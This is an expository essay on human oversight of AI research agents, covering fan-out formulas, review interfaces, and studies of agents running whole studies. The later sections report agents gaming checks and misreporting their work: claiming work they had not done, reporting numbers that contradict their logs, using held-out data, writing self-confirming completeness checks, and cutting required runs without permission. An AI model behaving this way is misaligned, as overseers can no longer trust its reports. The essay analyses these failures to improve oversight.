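### Two legs and a one-frame error

Another task in the laboratory was to label each moment of a leg's movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). Ryo starts with a plot of the left and right front leg tips over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one trace should rise as the other falls. If the traces don't alternate, something has already gone wrong, and Ryo can see this in seconds without reading any code.

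Next, the agent has to calculate the leg's speed, smooth it so that noise doesn't make the labels flicker, and label the leg as standing below 20 millimeters per second and swinging above that. These labels only make sense during walking, so the agent also has to line them up with a second file that records when the fly is walking.

Ryo described an error at this point that the plot may not show. Python counts from 0, while MATLAB, another programming language that many laboratories use, counts from 1. If an agent passes frame numbers from one to the other without converting them, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs, the traces still alternate, and the walking periods appear in roughly the right places.

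The videos in the benchmark by Horstmann and colleagues have about 150 frames per second. A two-second plot therefore covers about 300 frames, and a one-frame shift is about 0.3% of its width, which is very hard to see. But if a leg stands for 10 frames and swings for 5, the same shift mislabels one frame at each of the two transitions, which is 2 frames in every 15, or 13% of the labels.

How much a one-frame error matters depends on what is being measured. It doesn't change the length of each stance, because the beginning and end move together, and it hardly changes an average over a long period of light. But if a laboratory measures how quickly flies react to the light, and the reaction takes 20 milliseconds, or three frames, the error changes the result by a third. Horstmann and colleagues' light times start from 1 and their data arrays from 0, so they wrote these counting conventions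 into their prompts.

Having the agent inspect the plots itself may not work, because the agents in that benchmark were bad at this. Horstmann and colleagues reviewed the times agents looked at images of their own work. In every task where this happened, agents misread an image, dismissed it or chose the wrong one more often than they used one to fix a problem. One agent saw that its pictures of flies were crooked, blamed the wings instead of its own faulty rotation code, and went on to train a model. These agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better.

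### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the overseer can see and interpret the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the overseer can direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's access to data or forbidding a procedure.
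- **Intervention:** the overseer can stop, correct or undo the work in time.

Managers need to know how well an agent performs on the specific task they give it. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of newer agents on real image-analysis tasks from biology, scores varied much more between tasks than between agents, so an agent's good general reputation is weak evidence of how it will handle a particular analysis.

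Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh find that companies nevertheless emphasize intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong setting in a low-level command. An agent that asks for approval only after doing something irreversible gives the person no control over that action. In the fly task, an overseer could have approved a plan to "compare average speeds with the light on and off" without learning that the agent would use only one fly.

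### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh sort oversight into three practices by when it happens. **Auditing** happens after the run and is how the team discovered the one-fly shortcut. It can come too late if someone has already used the result, and the records can be very long. The five agents in a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages takes about half an hour, and systems that run continuously produce far more. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading the records, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

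**Monitoring** happens during the run, so the overseer has to interpret much of the same material before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signals that reveal important failures, instead of everything the agent does. The leg traces are a good example. But the laboratory's team didn't watch agents continuously, so the case doesn't show that a person would catch the error in time.

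**Steering** happens before the run, when the overseer sets limits, such as which files the agent may open, and gives guidance about the method. An instruction to average each fly's data first would have ruled out the shortcut, but the overseer has to know to give it.

The lab debated how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens and so cost more.

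Rachel's worry applies mainly to benchmarks. An overseer who only wants a correct result has no reason to withhold the method. But writing it down takes time, and the agent may not follow it. When Horstmann and colleagues gave agents the instructions for every stage at once, nearly half of the model files for two of the stages broke the required format and couldn't be evaluated. Agents that received the same instructions one stage at a time didn't make these errors. Software developers report a similar problem in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). They configured and instructed their agents in advance but still felt they had little control over how the agents worked.

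*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for acting early, because intervening in every action removes the autonomy that makes agents useful, and some harmful patterns become clear only after the harm is done. That is a good argument for steering, but auditing is still necessary because an overseer can't forbid a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### Blame without control

Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little power to prevent it. The term refers to the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash.

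The fly cases are weak evidence for this because the team had the traces and the expertise to find the shortcut, and nobody took the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, from an experiment in which 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such errors, although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

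In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but their extra checks were often too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look for mistakes. One program was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the error but didn't recognize it.

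So a person's final approval offers less protection than it seems to. But these participants had some ability to prevent the failure, since they could read the code and run their own tests. Those who fixed the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't. After participants saw their first-round results, the share of errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of errors and beginners 17%. The term "crumple zone" is a much better fit for a beginner who has to approve code they can't judge than for an expert who didn't take the time to check it. The tasks were short and low-stakes, so scientists checking their own research might do better.

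In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, and they propose ways to support those users. One is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. For example, the fly laboratory could shift one file by a frame and see whether its usual checks detect the shift. Another is to choose an approver who doesn't benefit from approving the work. This is difficult in research, where the person checking a result often hopes to publish it, but a colleague from another project could do it. The paper doesn't test these proposals. Passi also co-wrote the fieldwork and the study of developers, so the three works are not independent support for the same view.

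A good reply to the complaint about blame is that a named person must still answer for a published result. Readers need someone who can explain the method, correct an error or retract the paper, and an agent can't take on that duty. Schwartz accepted full responsibility for a paper whose calculations Claude had done. Horstmann and colleagues, who acknowledge using language models to help with figures and prose, likewise state that all the analyses and conclusions are their own. A scientist may have to correct an error without being at fault for it, if no reasonable check would have caught it.

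Unlike many of the people Elish describes, an author can also refuse to publish until they understand how the agent got the result. Missing or unreadable traces are a reason to wait or redo the analysis.

The reply is less convincing when a junior researcher has to approve an agent's work by Friday and has no authority to delay it. Passi and Singh therefore want organizations to specify who can stop an agent, inspect its records and demand a rerun, and to give those people time and training. They also want organizations to secure access to the relevant logs before adopting an agent, and to treat departures from the proper method as reportable incidents. The laboratory would then have to report the one-fly result even though its numbers were within tolerance.

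## Six weeks of continuous experiments and the limits of human attention

The biology team reviewed its agents' work after each run finished, which becomes harder when the runs never stop. In 2026 Kitano and colleagues reported what they learned from operating a system whose agents collect techniques, propose experiments and run them around the clock. The system produced about 200 proposals in six weeks.

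Two hundred proposals over six weeks is almost seven per working day, though it is far fewer than the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues. If a person needed half an hour to judge each proposal and its result, the reviewing would take more than three hours a day for as long as the system ran.

### What the operators learned

Kitano and colleagues found live monitoring overwhelming. An agent writes faster than a person reads. Nobody can watch day and night for six weeks, and someone who looks away for an hour has to catch up before the next page makes sense.

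Many of the "agent errors" turned out to be machine failures, which need a different response. If a training run stops because the agent wrote faulty code, a clearer brief might prevent the same error next time, but if the disk was full, a new rule only makes the brief longer. Zimmer and colleagues advise basing each rule on a failure that somebody saw, but this works only if the overseer has correctly identified the cause. A script can check the disk, memory and graphics processors before anyone reads the agent's report, so these failures needn't take up a researcher's time.

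The operators also had to package results for quick inspection. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey from September, describes scientists who mostly have to devise their own checks, and proposes that the tools supply checking material along with the code, such as a small dataset that a person can run through the code and inspect the output. Several respondents already did this by hand. The tool could also list what it has checked, such as whether it compared the output with known values. In the fly task, five flies with a few frames each would have been enough. Anyone could work out the correct average in a minute, and an agent that used only one fly would get a visibly different number unless that fly happened to be typical.

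Finally, the team paused new proposals because execution quality had become the bottleneck. Suppose agents propose five experiments a day but the system can carry out only three properly. After six weeks, 84 experiments are either waiting or badly done, and more proposals would only add to them. The badly done ones may be worse than the waiting ones, since people may drop a good idea after a failed run. Pausing proposals leaves more time to find out why experiments fail.

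Kitano and colleagues were observing themselves, and they were judging a system they had built and already understood. Their account is good evidence that these problems occur, but it can't show how common they are elsewhere. An operator new to the system might have struggled with different problems.

### The fan-out formula

How many agents can one person oversee? Robotics researchers studied a similar question in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to direct several robots. They called the number of robots a person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities:

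fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Attention time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. For a research agent, attention time includes reading the report, checking the result and writing the next brief.

Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes and then needs 12 minutes of the overseer's attention. Each cycle takes 72 minutes, so the fan-out is 72/12 = 6 agents. After dealing with the first agent, the overseer spends 12 minutes on each of the other five and finishes the last just as the first is ready again. If each result takes 30 minutes to check instead, the cycle is 90 minutes and the fan-out is 90/30 = 3.

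Six agents is a maximum, and reaching it requires 40 reviews in an eight-hour day without a break. It also requires the agents to finish at regular intervals. When one review takes 30 minutes instead of 12, every other agent has to wait. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found some evidence that operators are more effective below their full capacity, although this came from a simulation in which several operators shared the robots.

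### Why longer runs may not help

In the formula, a longer unattended time raises the fan-out if attention time stays the same. But a longer run usually leaves more to review, and it may also take longer to set up. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time if the operator describes the task in formal logic, but writing the description takes so long that the operator ends up worse off. Similarly, an overnight run may need a much more careful brief than a one-hour run.

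A simple extension of the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose attention time has a fixed part, *f*, for remembering what the agent was doing and writing the next brief, and a part that grows with the run. If the run lasts *N* minutes and each minute of it needs *r* minutes of review, then

fan-out = 1 + *N* / (*f* + *rN*)

As *N* grows, this approaches 1 + 1/*r*, however long the agent can work alone. The table uses a fixed part of 6 minutes.

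| Review per hour of agent work | Length of run | Attention time | Fan-out | Highest possible fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 12 minutes | 6 | 11 |
| 6 minutes | 8 hours | 54 minutes | 9.9 | 11 |
| 24 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3 | 3.5 |
| 24 minutes | 8 hours | 198 minutes | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Going from one hour to eight raises the fan-out from 6 to almost 10 when the work is easy to check, but hardly changes it when the work is hard to check. In the second case, the overseer would gain far more by making the review faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on who answers for agents' actions, cites earlier research that similarly concludes that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. Much research is like this. Schwartz, for example, spent far more hours on oversight than his agent needed to work through its plan.

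Review time could also grow faster than the length of the run. In exploratory work, each experiment depends on what the agent concluded from earlier ones, so an undetected error in the second hour can invalidate the next six hours of work. The overseer then has to work out which later results depended on the error. If an eight-hour run of this kind took five hours to review, the fan-out would be 2.6, lower than for the one-hour runs.

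### What happened when people directed robots

In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a slightly simpler version of the formula by having people direct simulated robots through mazes to find hidden targets. The least capable robot drove straight ahead until it hit something. A second type could bounce off obstacles, and a third could plan a route around those it could see. Groups of eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots available, more than anyone could use. Olsen and Wood counted how many robots were moving on average.

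| Robot | Average number moving, many obstacles | Average number moving, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were the same for all three types, so the formula predicts that each robot needs about the same amount of attention. The calculated attention times were similar, between 2.7 and 3.4 in the study's units. The researchers calculated them from the other two quantities because they couldn't observe when an operator was thinking about a particular robot.

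Removing some obstacles raised the best robot's fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage, from 5 to 9. There is therefore unlikely to be one correct number of research agents per person, even for the same person and the same model. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarizes the maze study as showing a plateau at about eight robots, but notes that the plateau probably depends on the task and that some tasks have none, so eight is not a general human limit.

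Olsen and Wood first measured unattended time by placing a robot at a random location, giving it a goal and waiting until it stopped. The results were consistently too high because, in practice, operators saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. They also gave the robots easier goals than they could handle, because they didn't trust them with harder ones. Time horizons for AI agents are a similar measure, so they too probably overstate how long an overseer would leave an agent alone.

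The researchers also varied the robots' speed. A slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so an operator can leave it alone for longer. When the robots that drove straight ran at a third of their highest speed, the average number moving rose from 0.9 to 2.5. But the total distance they covered, estimated roughly by multiplying the number moving by their speed, barely changed (8.0 and 7.6). For the bouncing robots, cutting the speed to a fifth raised the number moving from 1.6 to 4.4, while the total distance fell by almost half. The number of agents at work is therefore a poor measure of what a laboratory gets done, because a person can keep dozens of agents busy if every experiment takes three days.

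Counting all movement as useful work also overstates how much gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. An agent that keeps submitting near-duplicates, as one did in the Arcadia runs, would also count as active.

### The cost of switching between agents

The operator's attention time includes deciding which robot to deal with, working out its situation, planning what it should do next, and giving the instruction. In the maze study, giving the instruction was usually a minor part. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the situation probably limits fan-out the most, whatever the robot can do.

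The speed experiment somewhat supports this. As the average number of bouncing robots rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the attention each one needed rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. That fits the idea that operators lose time choosing between robots and remembering what each was doing, though the robots' speed also changed.

If this carries over to research agents, the worked example underestimates attention time by holding it constant. An overseer might need 12 minutes to review a result with one agent but 15 with six, because they have to recall the hypothesis, the data and the last correction each time. At 15 minutes, the fan-out falls from 6 to 5. Recalling these details presumably takes longer for six unrelated projects than for six experiments on one question. A short note at the top of each report giving the question, the last decision and the reason for it could reduce that time.

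Software can choose which agent the overseer should check next, but a poor choice may be worse than checking the agents in turn. Olsen and Goodrich describe a system that directs the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. If one has a broken wheel, the system keeps sending the operator back to a robot they should abandon. An alarm for stalled experiments would have the same weakness in a laboratory where many apparent agent errors are machine failures.

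The formula also treats the robots as independent, but research agents that share findings can pass errors to one another. A person who reviewed each agent's work separately would miss the connection between these errors, and comparing the agents' work takes time that the formula leaves out.

### What people miss when they review an agent's work

The fan-out formula includes the overseer's minutes of attention but not how many errors the overseer finds in that time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with an agent that browses the web to complete tasks and answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

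In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the price for a child because it couldn't find it. Only three of the participants noticed. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

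The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to review, almost nine minutes on average compared with six and a half for the other two. The comparison is rough because the designs came with different questions.

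Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the fly laboratory, looking at the method exposed the error, but the flowchart showed these participants the plan only at a high level, where a faulty step like the one-fly shortcut is invisible.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links into the full trace and compared this interface with the original one. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the original and 77% with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

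When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as a medium-sized effect, but the confidence interval includes zero. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 before.

One possible reason is that the new interface put a green check mark next to each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers placed these marks by hand, but they relied on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even when that account was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

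Packaging results for quick inspection, as Kitano and colleagues had to, can save time without helping the reader find more errors. The check marks would be safer if they came from a separate test instead of the agent's report. The list of assumptions seems worth keeping, because participants valued it and some used it to find errors. A research agent could list the values it estimated, the data it left out and what it looked for but couldn't find.

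The studies were small, the questions covered topics such as prices and opening hours, and participants in the third study had about five minutes per answer. Scientists reviewing work in their own field would probably do better. But at a high fan-out, even a much lower rate of missed errors would let wrong results through regularly. Suppose eight of the 40 results in that eight-hour day are wrong. At the rate in the third study, the overseer would accept three or four of them. If the overseer missed only one in eight, one wrong result would still get through every day, and other agents might build on it overnight.

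### Untested ideas and time spent checking

Some evidence suggests that scientists in general now have more ideas than they can test. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

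This resembles the situation in which Kitano and colleagues paused their agents' proposals. But a backlog of hypotheses can have a different cause from a backlog of reviews. A biologist may be waiting for a laboratory to become free, and more attention wouldn't shorten that wait. The survey also covers every use of AI, including chatbots, and it recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users. It is therefore weak evidence of how many agents a person can manage.

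The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes, which still leaves a large gain. But most of these people are probably checking short answers or pieces of code. Checking may take a larger share when an agent returns a whole study, as it did for Schwartz.

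Scientists also seem to choose where to focus their attention. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. That seems a sensible way to use limited attention, but the study can't show whether they questioned the right outputs. It also counts only follow-ups in the chat, so it misses checks made elsewhere, such as recalculating a result by hand.

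## Agents that run whole studies with little supervision

Kitano and colleagues had to judge experiments as their agents proposed them. Other researchers have given agents little more than a subject and computing resources, and looked at the work only at the end. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents whose only assignment was to advance research on one topic or in one field. In less than two months they wrote more notes, draft papers, proofs and code than the people running them could quickly review, and those people expected to need months to get through it all. This shows that such agents produce a lot, but not how much of it is correct. Two larger studies from autumn 2026 did examine the finished work, and their findings about its quality seem at first to conflict.

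### Fifteen open problems

For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The papers cover subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each follow-up requires only a computer. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups and produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

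The agents received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposed direction, the parts of the method to leave unchanged, a list of files to hand in, and the conditions for success. In one materials science task, for instance, the strongest result required matching an older model's accuracy with at most half of the training data. The instructions stated every criterion used in grading. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding out where a method stops working, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question. The agents had no time limit, and when one stopped, software could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work.

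GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, graded every submission four times. It judged whether the paper was honest about the work, whether it had all the required parts, and whether the result met the scientist's conditions. Only 21 submissions passed the honesty check, one of those was also complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions.

This standard is very strict because a submission had to pass every item, and there were about 79 items per submission. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each item would pass all 79 only about 20% of the time. The judge also faulted 128 submissions for inadequate files or records, such as the lack of a plan dated before the evaluation, but only 83 for missing the scientific targets, so some of the papers may contain useful science.

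However, agents have also done badly when scientists judged whole papers instead of lists of items. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged what was good enough to publish.

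### What the integrity check found

The honesty check in *Into the Unknown* compares each submitted paper with its code and logs to see, for example, whether each number traces to a recorded result and whether the code does what the paper describes. Most of the 114 submissions that failed had more than one kind of problem.

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
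| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The agent claimed work it had not completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| Baseline results are wrong | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

Agents rarely typed results into the code, which is the clearest case of invention. The 68 false claims of completed work are harder to interpret, because they can range from small exaggerations to experiments that never happened. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, went through the judge's explanations and found many small discrepancies. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds after running nine.

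Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six had no source in the files, though the agent may have computed some of them without saving them. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. One paper reported the accuracy of the unmodified method as that of the new method. Another reported that computing requirements rose by a factor of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as the seconds a step had taken.

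So most of the bad numbers were not invented, but a reader who believes that the new method reached the old method's accuracy is still misled. The analysis covers only numbers, so it doesn't show how many of the 68 false claims were about whole experiments that never took place. The most useful finding for an overseer is that searching the agent's files for a reported number is a poor check. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because nearly all of them were somewhere in the files, so the overseer has to find out which run produced the number.

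The total of 114 also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in the work of OpenAI's agents, so an OpenAI judge favoring its own family probably doesn't fully explain those agents' high scores.

Differences between agents were much larger. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed, including Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5. An overseer should therefore not assume that a current model fails as often as these agents did overall. Giving a weak agent more time doesn't seem to help, since an agent's longer runs were no more honest or complete than its shorter ones.

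### How agents convinced themselves they had finished

Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 submissions to find out why agents with so much time and such detailed instructions still fell short. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that it had met a requirement. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its program for launching the experiments left out one of the sizes. The agent then wrote a completeness check that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

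In 34 traces, the agent reported that it had missed a requirement instead of trying to fix the problem. In 21, it reduced the work without permission, for example by arguing that required runs would give the same result as others instead of doing them. Some of these reductions were sensible. One agent ran a baseline once instead of ten times because the baseline contained no randomness and every run would have been identical. But if an agent doesn't disclose such a decision, the overseer can't tell a harmless shortcut from a damaging one. A supervisor agent that prevents early changes of direction might help, though it could also keep an agent on a hopeless approach.

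### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

The other study looks much more encouraging. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project that Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led at alphaXiv, a platform for research papers. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that shared a server for papers and a chat workspace. People supplied topics, budgets and hardware, and were supposed to leave all coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about open language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

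In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours of posting them. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents reproduced every headline finding they tested by recomputing it from the saved files.

That last result is good evidence that agents copied their numbers correctly, but recomputing a number can't reveal a fault in the program that produced it. One laboratory's agents had founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code behind three submissions awaiting review. It found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Recomputing the last program's result from its files would have confirmed it,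 even though it was false. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

Reviewers that read only the text were much less useful. They cost under four cents per review and caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions described their limitations, and the editor remarked that these reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts are faulty, an objection from such a reviewer raises the probability of a fault from 50% to only 52% (11/21).

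An agent made the reviewers' criticism far more informative by turning 276 of their objections into scripts and running them on the papers' data. Of the 156 objections that the reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An overseer should therefore have an agent test all of a model's objections, including the minor ones, before accepting or dismissing any.

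The agents also interpreted results poorly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a study can be too small to detect one. Agents once mistook machine failures for a discovery, plotting thousands of errors from an overloaded service and describing them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Kitano and colleagues had found that many apparent agent errors were also machine failures.

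### How few new ideas appeared

In a blind comparison, two Gemini models rated agent papers and 202 human preprints from the same months. On a ten-point scale, the agent papers scored about two points higher on rigor and on how well their claims fitted their evidence, but 0.39 lower on novelty and 0.30 lower on significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than humans', but Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. The other 34 did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The ratings are also weak evidence because the two models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested elsewhere in the study failed a basic check with scrambled words.

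The difference is larger in a comparison within one field, continual learning, which studies how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agent studies. Most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and stopped there.

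The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which tend to favor new methods, while the agent studies had not been selected this way. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than it appears, though selection seems unlikely to explain all of it. When the agents could see each other's scores, they also converged on an early leader's approach, much as the undirected agents in Wen's experiment converged on a few methods.

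Agents can produce new results on problems where a computer can check the answer. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, Wesley (2026) describes agents that chose their own directions on 12 mathematical construction problems and two further case studies. They obtained new results on five of the problems. One result was a set of exact arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, which anyone can verify by calculating distances. The agents also proved theorems explaining how some of their constructions work.

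### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the difference comes from the task. In *Into the Unknown*, an agent had to reach a target set by someone else, and its submission failed if its method did. In the society, an agent could choose a smaller question within its topic and report a negative answer. The 34 agents that wrote up a known shortfall would have failed in the first setting but might have had a respectable negative result in the second.

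The society's work was also easier to check, because the experiments used small models and another agent could rerun them. A rule about keeping records doesn't seem to be enough, since the instructions in *Into the Unknown* also required every number to trace to a log, and 85 submissions still contradicted their records. The agents in that study reviewed only their own work and decided for themselves when it was complete, whereas the society's agents could read one another's code and criticize one another in public. They also lost little by admitting an error, because a negative result earned as much credit as a positive one.

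Nobody applied the same check to both sets of papers, so I would not conclude that the society's were much more honest. The editor found a gap between code and claims in all three submissions it examined, and the journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Many of these papers might well have failed the integrity check by Lee and colleagues. Neither study tested the effects of task, review and credit separately, so we don't know how much each one matters relative to the others.

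### Letting the agent choose the question

In both studies, people still decided at least the topic. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system from October in which a person writes one or two sentences about the area and the agent does the rest. The agent lists at least twelve questions and discards weak ones by asking, for example, whether the answer already follows from definitions, whether public data could show that the answer is wrong, and which decision each possible answer would change. A different model criticizes the top five, and the agent picks one using its own scores. After the agent writes the paper, a model from another company reruns the analysis and reviews the paper.

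All five reported runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. Other AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, a lower standard than that of a main conference. However, these reviewers read only the text, and the society's experience suggests that this is a poor way to judge a paper.

The 13 development runs are more useful to an overseer, because they suggest how strongly a single sentence can influence an agent's choice. When the instructions named future AI research agents as the readers, 16 of 19 candidate questions in one run were about language models or research practice. When the instructions suggested societal problems and open data, 14 of 15 were about topics such as water, energy and health. In another run, 7 of 15 questions were about storage, compression and caching, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's storage and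 computing. Fujimura changed several things between runs, so these are not controlled comparisons. Still, an overseer who asks an agent for ideas should check whether the ideas merely reflect the wording of the request.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined more than 90,000 proposals. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and proposed research, which the study compared with what the same fields published in 2026. The models often proposed the tasks and methods that researchers went on to use, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. Such ideas were therefore more likely to be weak than to be opportunities others had missed.

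Agents may also be better at suggesting experiments than at choosing between them. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. For agents using one of the four larger models, about three of the five met the study's standard. But the study found no evidence that an agent's favorite was better than the one it wrote first. It seems sensible to ask an agent for several options and ignore its ranking.

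### What agreement with experts measures

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs and uses only judgments the researchers made with strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time.

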